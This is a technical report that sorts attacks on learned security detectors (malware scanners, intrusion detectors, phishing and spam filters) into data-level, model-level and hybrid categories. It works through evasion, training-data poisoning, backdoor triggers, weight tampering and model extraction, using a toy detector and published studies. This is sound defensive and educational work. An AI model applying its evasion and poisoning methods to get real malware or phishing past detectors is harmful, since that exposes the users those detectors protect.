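# Classifying attacks on machine-learning security detectors as data-level, model-level or hybrid

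## Learned detectors and the points where an attacker can change them

A learned detector is a security tool that classifies inputs as malicious or benign with a model trained on examples rather than with rules written by an analyst. Antivirus products use such models to check files, network monitors use them to check traffic, and browsers and mail services use them to catch phishing pages and spam. Attackers try to defeat all of these tools. The study of attacks on machine learning, and of defences against them, is called adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to the wording of a spam email could fool a simple learned filter and leave the message readable.

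One way to classify attacks on learned detectors is by whether the attacker changes the data (data-level), the model (model-level) or both (hybrid). This requires knowing fairly precisely where the data and the model sit inside a working detector.

### From a raw item to an alert

A Windows program that arrives as an email attachment is a string of bytes of arbitrary length. Most models need a list of numbers of fixed length, so code called a feature extractor converts the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a public benchmark covering 3.2 million files, along with an extractor that turns each file into 2,568 numbers. Some of these record how often each byte value occurs. Others come from the file's header, from its digital certificates (how many there are, whether one is self-signed, how recent the newest is) or from a search for 76 telltale strings and patterns.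 The model, in this case a large set of decision trees, computes a score from the numbers. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert or blocks the file.

The model receives only the numbers, which researchers call the feature space. They call the real file, packet or page the problem space. An attacker has to deliver a real program that still works, and Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that an edit can easily break one. For example, replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what the program does.

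Network intrusion detectors analyse traffic. A typical extractor groups packets into flows, each one a conversation between two machines, and computes quantities such as a flow's duration and the bytes sent each way. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes two general approaches. Signature-based detection looks for patterns known from past attacks, so it raises few false alarms but misses new attacks. Anomaly-based detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, which can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms. Learned models now do much of this detection, but often alongside signatures, and traffic that matches a signature may never reach a model.

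The best-documented learned detector for phishing is the classifier that Google switched on in November 2008, described by Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif (2010) in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*. The system first drops every address on a hand-made list of 2,778 trusted sites, without scoring them. For the remaining pages, one process extracts features from the address, such as whether a bare IP address replaces the host name or whether the address contains the word "login". A second process fetches the page and looks up where it is hosted, and a third extracts features from its content. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then gives the page a score. If the score is high enough, the system adds the page to the blacklist that browsers consult.

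Spam filters examine the sender as well as the content. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran (2022) lists the sender's IP address, domain and authentication among the signals, along with what users do with the mail. The filter must also convert the text into numbers, and spammers interfere with that step by using lookalike letters and invisible characters. Google (2023) built a new text converter for Gmail to handle these tricks.

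Systems vary widely in what they do with a detector's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined a commercial phishing detector that blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the doubtful ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it sent them 9,174 pages, out of hundreds of thousands, for the 40 most-targeted domains. They also describe Facebook's four-layer spam defences, which check for automation, illegitimate access to an account and abnormal activity before a model classifies the content in the last layer. They call the model "merely a single component" of the system, and any scheme for classifying attacks needs a place for attacks on the other components.

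### Training, labels and retraining

Training adjusts a model until its verdicts on a set of labelled examples match the labels as closely as the method allows. In security, those labels often come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues took their files from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products. They waited at least 30 days after a file first appeared, to give the products time to update, and then labelled it benign if no product detected it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did. They discarded the files in between. This procedure is sensible, but it makes "malicious" mean roughly that the antivirus industry considered the file malicious a month after it appeared.

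Whittaker and colleagues retrained Google's phishing classifier every day on about ten million samples from the previous three months, using Google's own published blacklist as the source of labels. They acknowledged that an error on the blacklist could teach the next model to repeat it, and that this model would then add more errors to the list. Human reviewers checked user reports to break such loops, though they reviewed less than one per cent of the system's input. In Gmail, users supply part of the training signal when they mark a message as spam or as wanted, and anyone with an account can do this, including spammers.

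Detectors need retraining because attackers keep producing new material, a problem known as concept drift. The *EMBER2024* detector was trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the following 12 weeks. It scored 0.997 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 on malware from families absent from the training set, and 0.57 on 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed. Part of each drop occurs because these two tests mixed a few thousand malicious files into 303,000 benign ones, and the score falls when malicious files are rarer, even if the model is no worse at recognising them. But the initially missed files outnumbered those from new families and still produced the lower score, so rarity cannot explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.57.

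### Notation and a toy detector

Some notation makes the later distinctions easier to state. Let x be the list of numbers extracted from an item and y its label. The training set D is a collection of pairs (x, y). The detector is f, and θ (theta) stands for its parameters, the numbers that training sets. A loss L(θ, D) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on the training set, and training looks for the parameters that make it smallest:

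θ* = argmin over θ of L(θ, D)

The trained detector then uses θ* to give a verdict f(x) on each new item. A change to D can therefore affect a verdict only through training, whereas a change to x leaves the parameters unchanged. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, also use θ for the parameters, but Biggio and Roli write w for the parameters and use θ for what the attacker knows.

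A toy malware detector with four yes/no features is enough to work through most attacks by hand. The weights are invented.

| Feature (1 if present, 0 if absent) | Weight |
|---|---|
| x₁: suspicious system call | +2.0 |
| x₂: packed code | +1.5 |
| x₃: certificate field present | −1.0 |
| x₄: common library imported | −0.8 |
| Bias (added to every file's score) | −1.0 |

The score is

s(x) = 2.0x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.0x₃ − 0.8x₄ − 1.0

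and the detector flags a file if s(x) is greater than 0. Packed code is code that someone has compressed or encrypted so that it unpacks only when the program runs. Malware authors like it, and so do some makers of ordinary installers. A malicious file with the first two features and neither of the others scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, and the detector flags it. An ordinary program with a certificate field and a common library scores −2.8 and passes. Here θ is just five numbers, the four weights and the bias. Google's phishing classifier had the same basic form, a weighted sum, but the features its designers saw in a single month could exceed a million.

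### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a malicious item that the detector lets through, and a false positive is a benign item that it flags. The toy detector makes both mistakes. A harmless packed installer with none of the other features scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, which is a false positive. A malicious file that makes the suspicious call but also has a certificate field and imports the common library scores 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.8, which is a false negative.

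Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it from 0 to 1 lets the installer pass, but also lets through a malicious file whose only feature is the suspicious call, because that file's score of 1.0 no longer exceeds the threshold. Lowering the bias by 1 would have the same effect, which is a good reason to count the threshold as part of the model.

At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the *EMBER2024* detector caught 94.48% of the malware in its test set. The set had 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files, so the detector missed roughly 16,700 malicious files and raised about 3,000 false alarms. Real traffic contains a much smaller share of malware. If a company scanned a million files a day and one in a thousand was malicious, the same rates would produce about 945 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, and analysts would soon stop reading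 them. This is why Joyce and colleagues say that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, and why Google's designers prioritized avoiding false positives over catching every phishing page.

### What an attacker could change

Four places in this machinery are open to change, at least in principle.

| Point of change | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item judged | The file, traffic, page or email, and through it x | A spammer rewords an email |
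| Training examples and labels | D | Accounts under a spammer's control mark spam as wanted mail |
| Model | Architecture, θ, threshold, updates | An insider lowers the toy detector's weight for packed code |
| Surrounding software | Feature extractor, lists of trusted sites, alert queue, response rules | An intruder adds a site to the list that skips the phishing model |

The model row includes updates because some models receive parameter changes from outside. In federated learning, for instance, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and a dishonest participant can send a harmful one.

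Attackers rarely have complete control, even over their own material. Whittaker and colleagues note that a phisher can alter a page's address almost at will but cannot falsify its hosting records, because victims' browsers need accurate records to find the page. An attacker may also be able to add examples to the training set without controlling their labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists that restriction separately among six attacker capabilities. The other five are control of the training data, control of the model, control of the items the model receives after deployment, control of source code, and query access. Control of source code covers the learning algorithm's code and the third-party libraries it uses, so it falls under both of the last two rows of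 the table. Query access means submitting items and seeing the answers, which on its own changes nothing inside the detector.

These places are also connected in a running system. An email first reaches the filter as an input. If a user reports it and the filter learns from the report, the email becomes part of D and slightly changes the next θ. A record of an attack therefore has to distinguish what the attacker changed from what changed as a result.

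### The attacker's goal, knowledge and access

Biggio and Roli divide attackers' goals by the kind of harm. An integrity violation gets malicious items past the detector without disturbing its normal operation, which produces false negatives. An availability violation disrupts the service for legitimate users, for example by causing so many false positives that the administrators turn the detector off. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts information about the model, its users or its data. Goals also range in breadth from getting a single file past the detector to making it fail on everything. The goal does not determine what the attacker changes. Someone who wants the toy detector to pass the file that scored 2.5 could try to alter the file, the training set or the weights.

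Attackers are conventionally divided into three grades by how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything about it and, in the toy case, could calculate any file's score by hand. Grey-box attackers cover the wide range between full knowledge and almost none. One might know the four features and that the model is a weighted sum, but not have the weights or the training set. They can still collect similar files, train a surrogate model (a stand-in for the real one) and plan the attack on that. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the detector's internals and may only be able to submit items and watch the result. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro call these three grades perfect, partial and zero knowledge.

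The term "zero knowledge" overstates how little the attacker knows. As Biggio and Roli observe, anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and needs some idea of the kind of features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only monitors how programs behave. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that researchers also use "black box" for quite different amounts of access, so a paper ought to state exactly what its attacker could do. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) offers a more exact description for intrusion detectors, with separate categories for access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and whether the attacker manipulates real traffic or only the features computed from it.

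The feedback attackers get from detectors varies widely. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants could submit as many altered phishing pages as they liked to seven detectors, each of which returned a probability between 0 and 1. A spammer on Facebook gets much less feedback, because the first layer of defence blocks rapid automated attempts, the same post may draw different responses at different times, and a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible.

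## Defining the categories and assigning an attack to one

Two attackers with the same goal, knowledge and feedback can still change quite different things. The three categories record only that difference.

In a data-level attack, the attacker changes only data. In one form, the input attack (which most authors call evasion), the attacker alters the item being judged and leaves the trained model unchanged. In the other, the training-data attack (or poisoning), the attacker adds, alters or relabels examples the model learns from. In a model-level attack, the attacker directly changes the model's parameters (including the threshold), its architecture, its updates, or the code that defines or trains it. A hybrid attack needs changes at more than one level to succeed, though some authors use "hybrid" for other mixtures.

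In the notation introduced earlier, an input attacker replaces x with x′, and a training-data attacker replaces D with D′. A model-level attacker writes new values into θ, or alters f or the procedure that computes θ*. A hybrid attacker has to combine a data-level change with a model-level one, for instance by planting a change in θ and then delivering an x′ that exploits it.

### Where the split comes from

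The older scheme divides attacks by their relation to training. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues separated causative attacks, which influence what the model learns, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the finished model or exploit its mistakes. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020), credit this group with the first ideas on threat modelling for machine learning. They add that the work mostly concerned intrusion detectors because people were using learned models in network security at the time. The causative attacks in this scheme work through the training data, so it has no obvious place for an intruder who overwrites the weights.

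Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, followed the data through the whole system: collection, processing, the model, and the action taken on the output. An attacker can interfere at any of these points, so this approach is close to classifying attacks by place. Their main headings follow timing, though, with one part on training and another on inference, when the trained model judges new items. Under training they describe two broad strategies. The attacker can alter the training data, by inserting new examples (injection) or editing existing ones (modification), or can tamper with the learning algorithm (logic corruption). They consider an attacker who can tamper with the algorithm very powerful and hard to defend against, since whoever controls the learning logic controls the model.

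*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a flat list of three attack types, arranged by how much access the attacker has. In data injection, the attacker can add examples but can't see the training set or the algorithm. In data modification, the attacker has full access to the training set. In logic corruption, the attacker can tamper with the algorithm.

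The distinction between data and model is already present, though not named, since injection and modification change D, while logic corruption changes the procedure that turns D into θ. But all three happen during training. Both surveys cover input attacks separately, and neither covers changes to a model already in use, because both assume that an attacker at that stage does not change the model's parameters. Neither therefore has a category for an insider who edits the weights of a running malware scanner.

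The older term "exploratory" has also shifted in meaning. Papernot and colleagues use it for every attack at inference time, including evasion. Chakraborty and colleagues treat evasion as a separate category and use "exploratory" only for attacks that gather information about the model. Anyone comparing older papers has to check which sense each one uses.

Breier and colleagues were the first of these authors to use "data attacks" and "model attacks" as headings. Their third and final group is attacks on the execution environment (the software and hardware on which the model runs), not hybrids.

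### The same attacks in six classifications

Later surveys define the categories differently. *Cybersecurity for AI Systems* (Sangwan et al., 2023) divides poisoning into dataset poisoning and model poisoning. Dataset poisoning includes data injection and data modification. Model poisoning covers three cases in which someone else handles the model: a contractor trains it, the user builds on a model that a third party has trained, or the training is federated.

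The review *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (Veprytska, Kharchenko and Illiashenko, 2025), published in a Bulgarian Academy of Sciences journal, comes closest to the labels used here. It covers seven types of attack, from floods of network traffic to poisoning and model theft, on the grounds that they represent network-level, content-level, data-level and model-level mechanisms. It does not match the attacks to the levels. Poisoning is presumably data-level, but the section on it also covers participants who corrupt the updates in federated learning. Evasion could be data-level or content-level.

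*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) groups 53 threats into nine domains, rather than levels, for estimating financial losses. The poisoning domain includes flipped labels, logic corruption and manipulated gradients (the corrections that training applies to a model's parameters), so it covers both data-level and model-level attacks. The taxonomy puts a tainted open-source model under poisoning but a compromised pre-trained model under supply chain, and it is hard to see how the two differ.

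Huwyler checked the taxonomy against 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and found a domain for every one. This is weak evidence that the taxonomy works for attacks on detectors, because 124 of the incidents fell under misuse, unreliable outputs or supply chain. Only nine fell under the other six domains, which include the two that cover poisoning and evasion. The check also doesn't show that a second person would have picked the same domain for each incident.

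Here is where each work puts four basic attacks:

| Work | Altered input | Altered training data | Direct change to the model | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Inference, integrity | Training, injection or modification | Training, logic corruption | Inference, privacy |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Evasion | Poisoning | Logic corruption | Exploratory |
| Breier and colleagues | Data attack | Data attack | Execution-environment attack | Model attack |
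| Sangwan and colleagues | White-box and black-box attacks | Dataset poisoning | Model poisoning | Model extraction |
| Veprytska and colleagues | Evasion | Poisoning | Poisoning | Model theft |
| Huwyler | Adversarial | Poisoning | Poisoning or supply chain | Adversarial and also IP threat |

The works agree fairly well on which attacks exist. They disagree about the groupings, and most of the disagreement comes from two words.

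### What "data" and "model" can mean

The "data-level" category may or may not group the inputs a model receives in operation with its training data. Breier and colleagues group them, defining data attacks as those that target any data the model uses, whether in training or in operation. A theoretical reason for doing so is that tampering with either can break the same assumption. Guarantees about how well a trained model will perform usually assume that the training examples and the later inputs come from the same source, with the same mix of cases. Papernot and colleagues observe that most attacks break this assumption, and that an attacker can do so by distorting either the training examples (poisoning) or the later inputs (evasion).

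Separating attacks on input data from attacks on training data is useful in practice because they require different access and take effect at different times. A spammer can reword an email without access to the filter's training set, while corrupting that set requires a way into it and does no damage until the filter is next trained. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the input data, the training data and the model as three places where a change can alter a model's outputs. The list covers accidents as well as attacks, so it also applies when a detector fails because ordinary traffic has drifted away from its training data.

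Whether an attack is an input attack or a training-data attack depends on what the altered item must do for the attack to work. Timing alone doesn't always separate the two, because some detectors learn continuously from the traffic they inspect, so a packet that arrives today is both an input and a future training example. If the attacker needs that packet to get past the detector, this is an input attack, even if the packet later slightly changes the model. It is a training-data attack if the attacker needs the detector to learn from the packet, even if the detector flags it on arrival.

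The best compromise is probably to keep one data-level category and always record the subtype. The statement "most attacks are data-level" is nearly useless without the subtype, because a reader can't tell whether that includes poisoning.

"Model-level" is the more troublesome term because it can mean either that the attacker changes the model or only that the attacker targets it. Breier and colleagues use the second sense. Their examples of model attacks are model inversion (recovering features of the data behind a model), membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training set) and model stealing. None of these changes the model's parameters. They list tampering with the model's storage, which changes the model directly, under the execution environment. So none of their examples of model attacks is a model-level attack as defined here.

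Grouping model theft with model tampering makes sense for a risk manager, who starts from the assets that need protection. A proprietary model is an asset whether an attacker copies it or tampers with it. But someone investigating why a malware scanner has started missing malware most needs to know whether the model was altered, and a shared category hides that. Copying the model leaves the scanner's verdicts unchanged, while overwriting it may make them wrong and means someone needs to restore the model.

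In this report, "model-level" means that the attacker changes the model. Some authors also include model stealing, so a survey using their definition could report a large share of model-level attacks even if none of them altered a model. This difference matters when comparing their counts with those of other authors.

### The assignment rule

The rule for assigning an attack is to classify it by what the attacker must change directly, not by what changes as a result.

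An attack's category depends only on what the attacker changes, so knowledge of the model is irrelevant. A white-box attacker who reads all five numbers in the toy detector and uses them to redesign a malicious file has changed only the file. An attacker who trains a surrogate model builds and adjusts their own model but leaves the detector's parameters unchanged.

An attack's category depends only on the changes it must make to succeed. Suppose an intruder alters a detector's weights so that the detector labels a certain program benign, and also gives the program a new icon that doesn't affect the verdict. The attack is model-level because only the change to the weights was necessary. Calling it hybrid because both the detector and the program changed would make the category depend on arbitrary choices by the attacker.

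The most serious objection is to the word "directly". Poisoning affects later verdicts only by altering the model's parameters, so it could be classed as a model-level attack. The objection has support in the literature, since Papernot and colleagues introduce data alteration and logic corruption together as two strategies for altering the model.

The toy detector shows what is at stake. A malicious file whose only feature is packed code scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the detector flags it. If the weight for packed code fell from 1.5 to 0.9, the file would score −0.1 and pass. An attacker could bring this about in two ways:

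- An insider with write access opens the model file and replaces 1.5 with 0.9.
- An outsider uploads a large number of harmless packed programs to a service that supplies training data. The labelling procedure correctly marks them benign, and the next training run lowers the weight to 0.9.

If the other weights end up the same in both cases, θ is identical, and examining the model alone can't distinguish the two attacks. But the insider needed write access to the model, while the outsider needed only an upload form. The evidence is also in different places, because the outsider's programs are still in D and the insider never changed D.

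If the defender retrains on the recorded D with code known to be clean, the insider's change disappears and the weight returns to 1.5, but the outsider's change reappears because the defender's own training procedure produces it. A defender who relied on a classification that put both attacks in one category might retrain and wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

Classifying attacks by their effects also creates a logical problem. If every downstream change counted, a phishing email that evaded a filter and later became a training example would be an input attack, a training-data attack and a model-level attack at once. Nearly every attack on a detector that keeps learning from its own traffic would count as hybrid.

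An older attack on Polygraph, a research tool that generated signatures for computer worms by learning from network traffic, illustrates the rule. As Papernot and colleagues recount, Perdisci and colleagues added noise to worm traffic so that Polygraph learned signatures from parts of the traffic unrelated to the worm's behaviour. The noise also shifted the threshold at which the classifier would use a signature. Under the assignment rule, this is a training-data attack, because the attacker only sends traffic and Polygraph adjusts its own threshold in response. Under an effects-based scheme, it would be a model-level attack, because the threshold is part of the model.

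The objection has merit in one situation. A company that buys a finished detector usually receives the parameters θ without the training data D or any record of how the vendor produced θ. If the detector behaves suspiciously, the company may be unable to tell whether someone corrupted the examples or edited the weights, but it can still inspect and repair the model in ways that work for both. For that company, "the model has been corrupted" is a useful description, and it lacks the fact it needs to apply the assignment rule. It should record the attack as "data-level or model-level, undetermined", because a guess would look like evidence to the next reader.

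### Applying the rule to six cases

The rule works as a short sequence of questions.

1. What must the attacker change for the attack to succeed? Leave out the attacker's own tools, and leave out items sent only to see how the detector responds.
2. Which of those things change only because the detector processed an earlier change? Cross them off.
3. Is anything left, and is all of it data or model? If nothing is left, or if what is left is something like a feature extractor or a list of trusted sites, the attack falls wholly or partly outside the categories, and the record should say so.
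4. Does the remainder consist of data, of the model, or of both? The answer gives data-level, model-level or hybrid. For data, also note whether it is the item judged, the training examples or both.

| Case | What the attacker must change directly | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A spammer swaps letters for lookalikes so that a filter passes an email | The email | Data-level (input attack) |
| A spammer's accounts mark spam as wanted mail, and the filter retrains on the reports | Training labels | Data-level (training-data attack) |
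| An insider lowers the toy detector's weight for packed code | A parameter | Model-level |
| A participant in federated learning scales up a harmful update so that it outweighs the others | The update | Model-level |
| A supplier edits a model to pass any file with a certain marker, then adds the marker to malware | Parameters and the malicious file | Hybrid |
| A competitor submits thousands of files and trains a copy on the verdicts | Nothing in the detector | None (extraction) |

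The first three cases are easy to classify. The federated case depends on whether the attacker manipulated the update itself or the examples used to produce it, which a brief report might not specify. Sangwan and colleagues describe attackers who multiply their updates in this way, which manipulates the update itself. Another participant might relabel some of the examples on their own machine, then follow the agreed training procedure and send the resulting update. That update would also harm the shared model, and the server might not be able to distinguish the two attacks, but this one would be data-level because the harm comes from the altered examples.

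The supplier's attack is hybrid because the malware benefits only if it carries the marker and the parameters have been edited. This is a backdoor, and the marker is its trigger. If the attacker had planted the same backdoor by slipping marked examples into the training set, the attack would be data-level, with both subtypes recorded, because the attacker would have changed only data. Knowing that an attack is a backdoor is therefore not enough to assign it a category.

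Extraction is hard to classify because the competitor submits files, as in an input attack, but doesn't need the detector to misclassify any of them. They could all be ordinary programs. If the competitor later used the copy to design malware that the original detector missed, that would be an input attack, and the copying would be preparation for it. Authors who include stealing under "model-level" would put the copying there, so recording the attack as "extraction" is clearer than giving only the category.

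### How the categories compare with NIST, ATLAS and the EU AI Act

Many organizations probably already use one of three official vocabularies, none of which sorts attacks by level. Their terms can be translated into data-level, model-level and hybrid, but the translation loses some information.

The NIST (2025) terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities are the nearest equivalent to levels, and the table below matches them to the categories. Query access appears twice because an attacker can use it both to plan an input attack and to extract a model.

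However, NIST arranges its index mainly by goal, so attacks at the same level are scattered across it. In the index for predictive AI, which is the kind detectors use, model poisoning has three identifiers, one each as an availability violation, an integrity violation and a supply chain attack. (In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the page that holds this part of the index, so readers may want to check identifiers against later corrections.) NIST also uses "poisoning" more broadly than many authors do. The term covers attackers who control the model's parameters or the algorithm's code during training, as well as those who control examples and labels, so classifying every NIST poisoning attack as "data-level" would be wrong for some of them.

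NIST's diagram of attacks and capabilities does help with backdoors. It connects backdoor poisoning to control of both the training data and the items the detector judges later. Both capabilities are at the data level, which agrees with the treatment of the data-only backdoor above.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI, along with mitigations. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage of an operation, and a technique is a way of achieving it. For example, the tactic "AI Model Access" in the data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) covers ways of gaining some level of access to a model. CyberDefenders, a security training site, counts 16 tactics and roughly 101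 techniques in the May 2026 release in its glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*.

Some technique names listed in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party archive, correspond closely to the categories, including "Evade AI Model", "Poison Training Data" and "Manipulate AI Model". But ATLAS breaks an operation into steps, while the three categories apply to an attack as a whole. An attacker who builds a surrogate and uses it to disguise a malicious file would have at least two entries in ATLAS, "Create Proxy AI Model" and "Evade AI Model". Under the assignment rule, this is one input attack. An ATLAS record therefore contains more information about how the attack unfolded, and someone can usually derive the category from it but cannot reconstruct the record from the category.

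Article 15 of the EU AI Act is not a classification but a legal requirement that high-risk AI systems be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, calls for measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack. Data poisoning (manipulating the training data set) and adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to cause a mistake) match the two data-level subtypes well. Model poisoning, defined as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", is much narrower than the model-level category. It excludes an insider who edits the weights of a deployed detector and a participant who sends a false update. Both attacks would still come under the paragraph's opening requirement, that systems resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance, if the insider or participant counts as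 such a party. The paragraph also mentions confidentiality attacks, which would include extraction, and "model flaws", which aren't attacks.

| Category here | NIST capability | ATLAS technique | Term in Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attack | Control of items judged, or query access | Evade AI Model | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Training-data attack | Control of training data | Poison Training Data | Data poisoning |
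| Model-level attack | Control of the model, sometimes of source code | Manipulate AI Model | Model poisoning, for pre-trained components only |
| Hybrid attack | Capabilities from both levels | More than one technique | No term |
| Extraction (outside the categories) | Query access | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Confidentiality attacks |

"Model poisoning" is the term in this table most likely to cause confusion. In the AI Act, it means corrupting pre-trained components, while NIST uses it for attacker control of the model. Veprytska and colleagues use it for corrupted updates in federated learning, and Sangwan and colleagues use it for all three of their situations. Anyone using the term in a report should state what the attacker changed.

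As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections that contain the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

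Even then, many learned detectors may never come under the article, because using a learned model doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. One way a detector can become high-risk is as a safety component of a regulated product, and the amending regulation ties a component's safety function to preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A detector that protects the controls of an industrial machine might have such a function. An ordinary spam filter almost certainly doesn't, and the article is useful to its makers mainly for its vocabulary.

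## Recognising attacks on the inputs a detector judges

In an input attack, the attacker looks for a version of the file, traffic, page or email that does the same job but gets a lower score from the detector.

### Evasion as a constrained search

Let s(x) be the score behind the verdict f(x), and suppose the detector flags any item that scores above 0. The attacker wants to solve

minimise s(x′) over all x′ in A(x)

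where A(x) is the set of feature lists that the attacker can really reach from x. The attack succeeds if s(x′) is 0 or less. The search varies x′ and holds θ fixed, so a paper that states its attack in this form is almost certainly describing an input attack. A poisoning paper would vary D.

The search method depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature affects the score. For a weighted sum like the toy detector, the gradient is the list of weights. A black-box attacker has to experiment. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, uses SimBA, which goes through the changeable features in random order and keeps any small change that lowers the score. If the detector returns only a verdict, the attacker can't see these small drops in the score and may practise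 on a surrogate first.

Researchers have treated evasion as an optimisation problem for over a decade. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, build on 2013 work by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, one version of which also penalised an x′ that looked unlike anything in the training data. (Pierazzi and colleagues call a search "hybrid" if it relies heavily on both gradients and trial and error. This has nothing to do with hybrid attacks.)

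Most of the disagreement about evasion research concerns A(x), the set of changes the attacker can make.

### Why a limit on the size of the change is wrong for files and traffic

Research on images usually lets A(x) contain every x′ within a small distance of x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Under the most common measure, the L∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single feature. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 0.03 means each pixel can change by up to 3% of the range. This makes sense for pictures, because a person won't notice such a change and almost any combination of pixel values is still a picture.

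The same limit is useless for the toy detector because its features are all 0 or 1. Any ε below 1 permits no valid change, while an ε of 1 permits every change, including removing a system call that the malware may need to work. Counting the changed features instead (the L0 norm) avoids this problem but treats adding an unused library the same as rewriting the core of the program.

For network traffic, a limit on the size of changes tends to be too loose. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that some features of a flow can be calculated from others. An attack that changes these features separately can produce a record that no real flow could generate, and none of the five attacks in that study guards against this. Resemblance to the original traffic is also the wrong goal, because the receiver does not compare the modified traffic with it. *PLAA* (2026) argues that malicious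 traffic needs to obey the rules of the network protocol, and that its similarity to the earlier malicious traffic matters much less.

A size limit can also be too strict, which is the more dangerous mistake for a defender. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin, a widely studied Android malware detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it, and it looks safer when measured by the number of changes. But the researchers evaded both, and the apps altered to evade Sec-SVM looked about as normal as those altered to evade Drebin. Adding extra features takes an attacker little effort if a program does it automatically.

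There are better ways to define A(x) without building real items. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* keeps a size limit but allows changes only to 42 features that the traffic's sender can influence, such as packet sizes and timing. After each change it rounds values that must be whole numbers, clips all values to the range in the training data, and puts each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. Under its limits of up to 0.2, a typical feature can at most roughly double, which someone who controls their own sending rate could plausibly achieve. It uses a limit of 0.5 only as a stress test.

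*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each edit instead of measuring distance. It looks for the minimal evasion cost, the smallest total that gets a phishing page past the detector. This is closer to how an attacker would think, but the result depends on how accurate the assumed costs are.

### What a real altered item has to satisfy

The most careful definition starts from the file itself, z, which the feature extractor φ maps to x = φ(z). A sequence of edits T turns z into a new file T(z). The attacker now minimises s(φ(T(z))), and Pierazzi and colleagues require T to meet four conditions.

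1. The edits are available to the attacker. Someone with only the compiled program may be able to add code but unable to remove any safely.
2. The item keeps its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the researchers define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass. A claim of preserved function is therefore only as good as the tests.
3. The item is plausible to a person who inspects it.
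4. The changes survive preprocessing, meaning any cleaning or filtering that doesn't involve the model. One earlier attack on Android detectors only added lines to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. A filter that strips unused permissions could undo it.

These conditions make the search much harder, because an attacker can rarely change one feature alone. Adding a call to some library may require importing other code that the call depends on, and this code has features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extras side-effect features and write them as η. The attacker aims for x + δ but gets

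φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

and η may push the score in either direction. For software, the attacker usually can't calculate it in advance.

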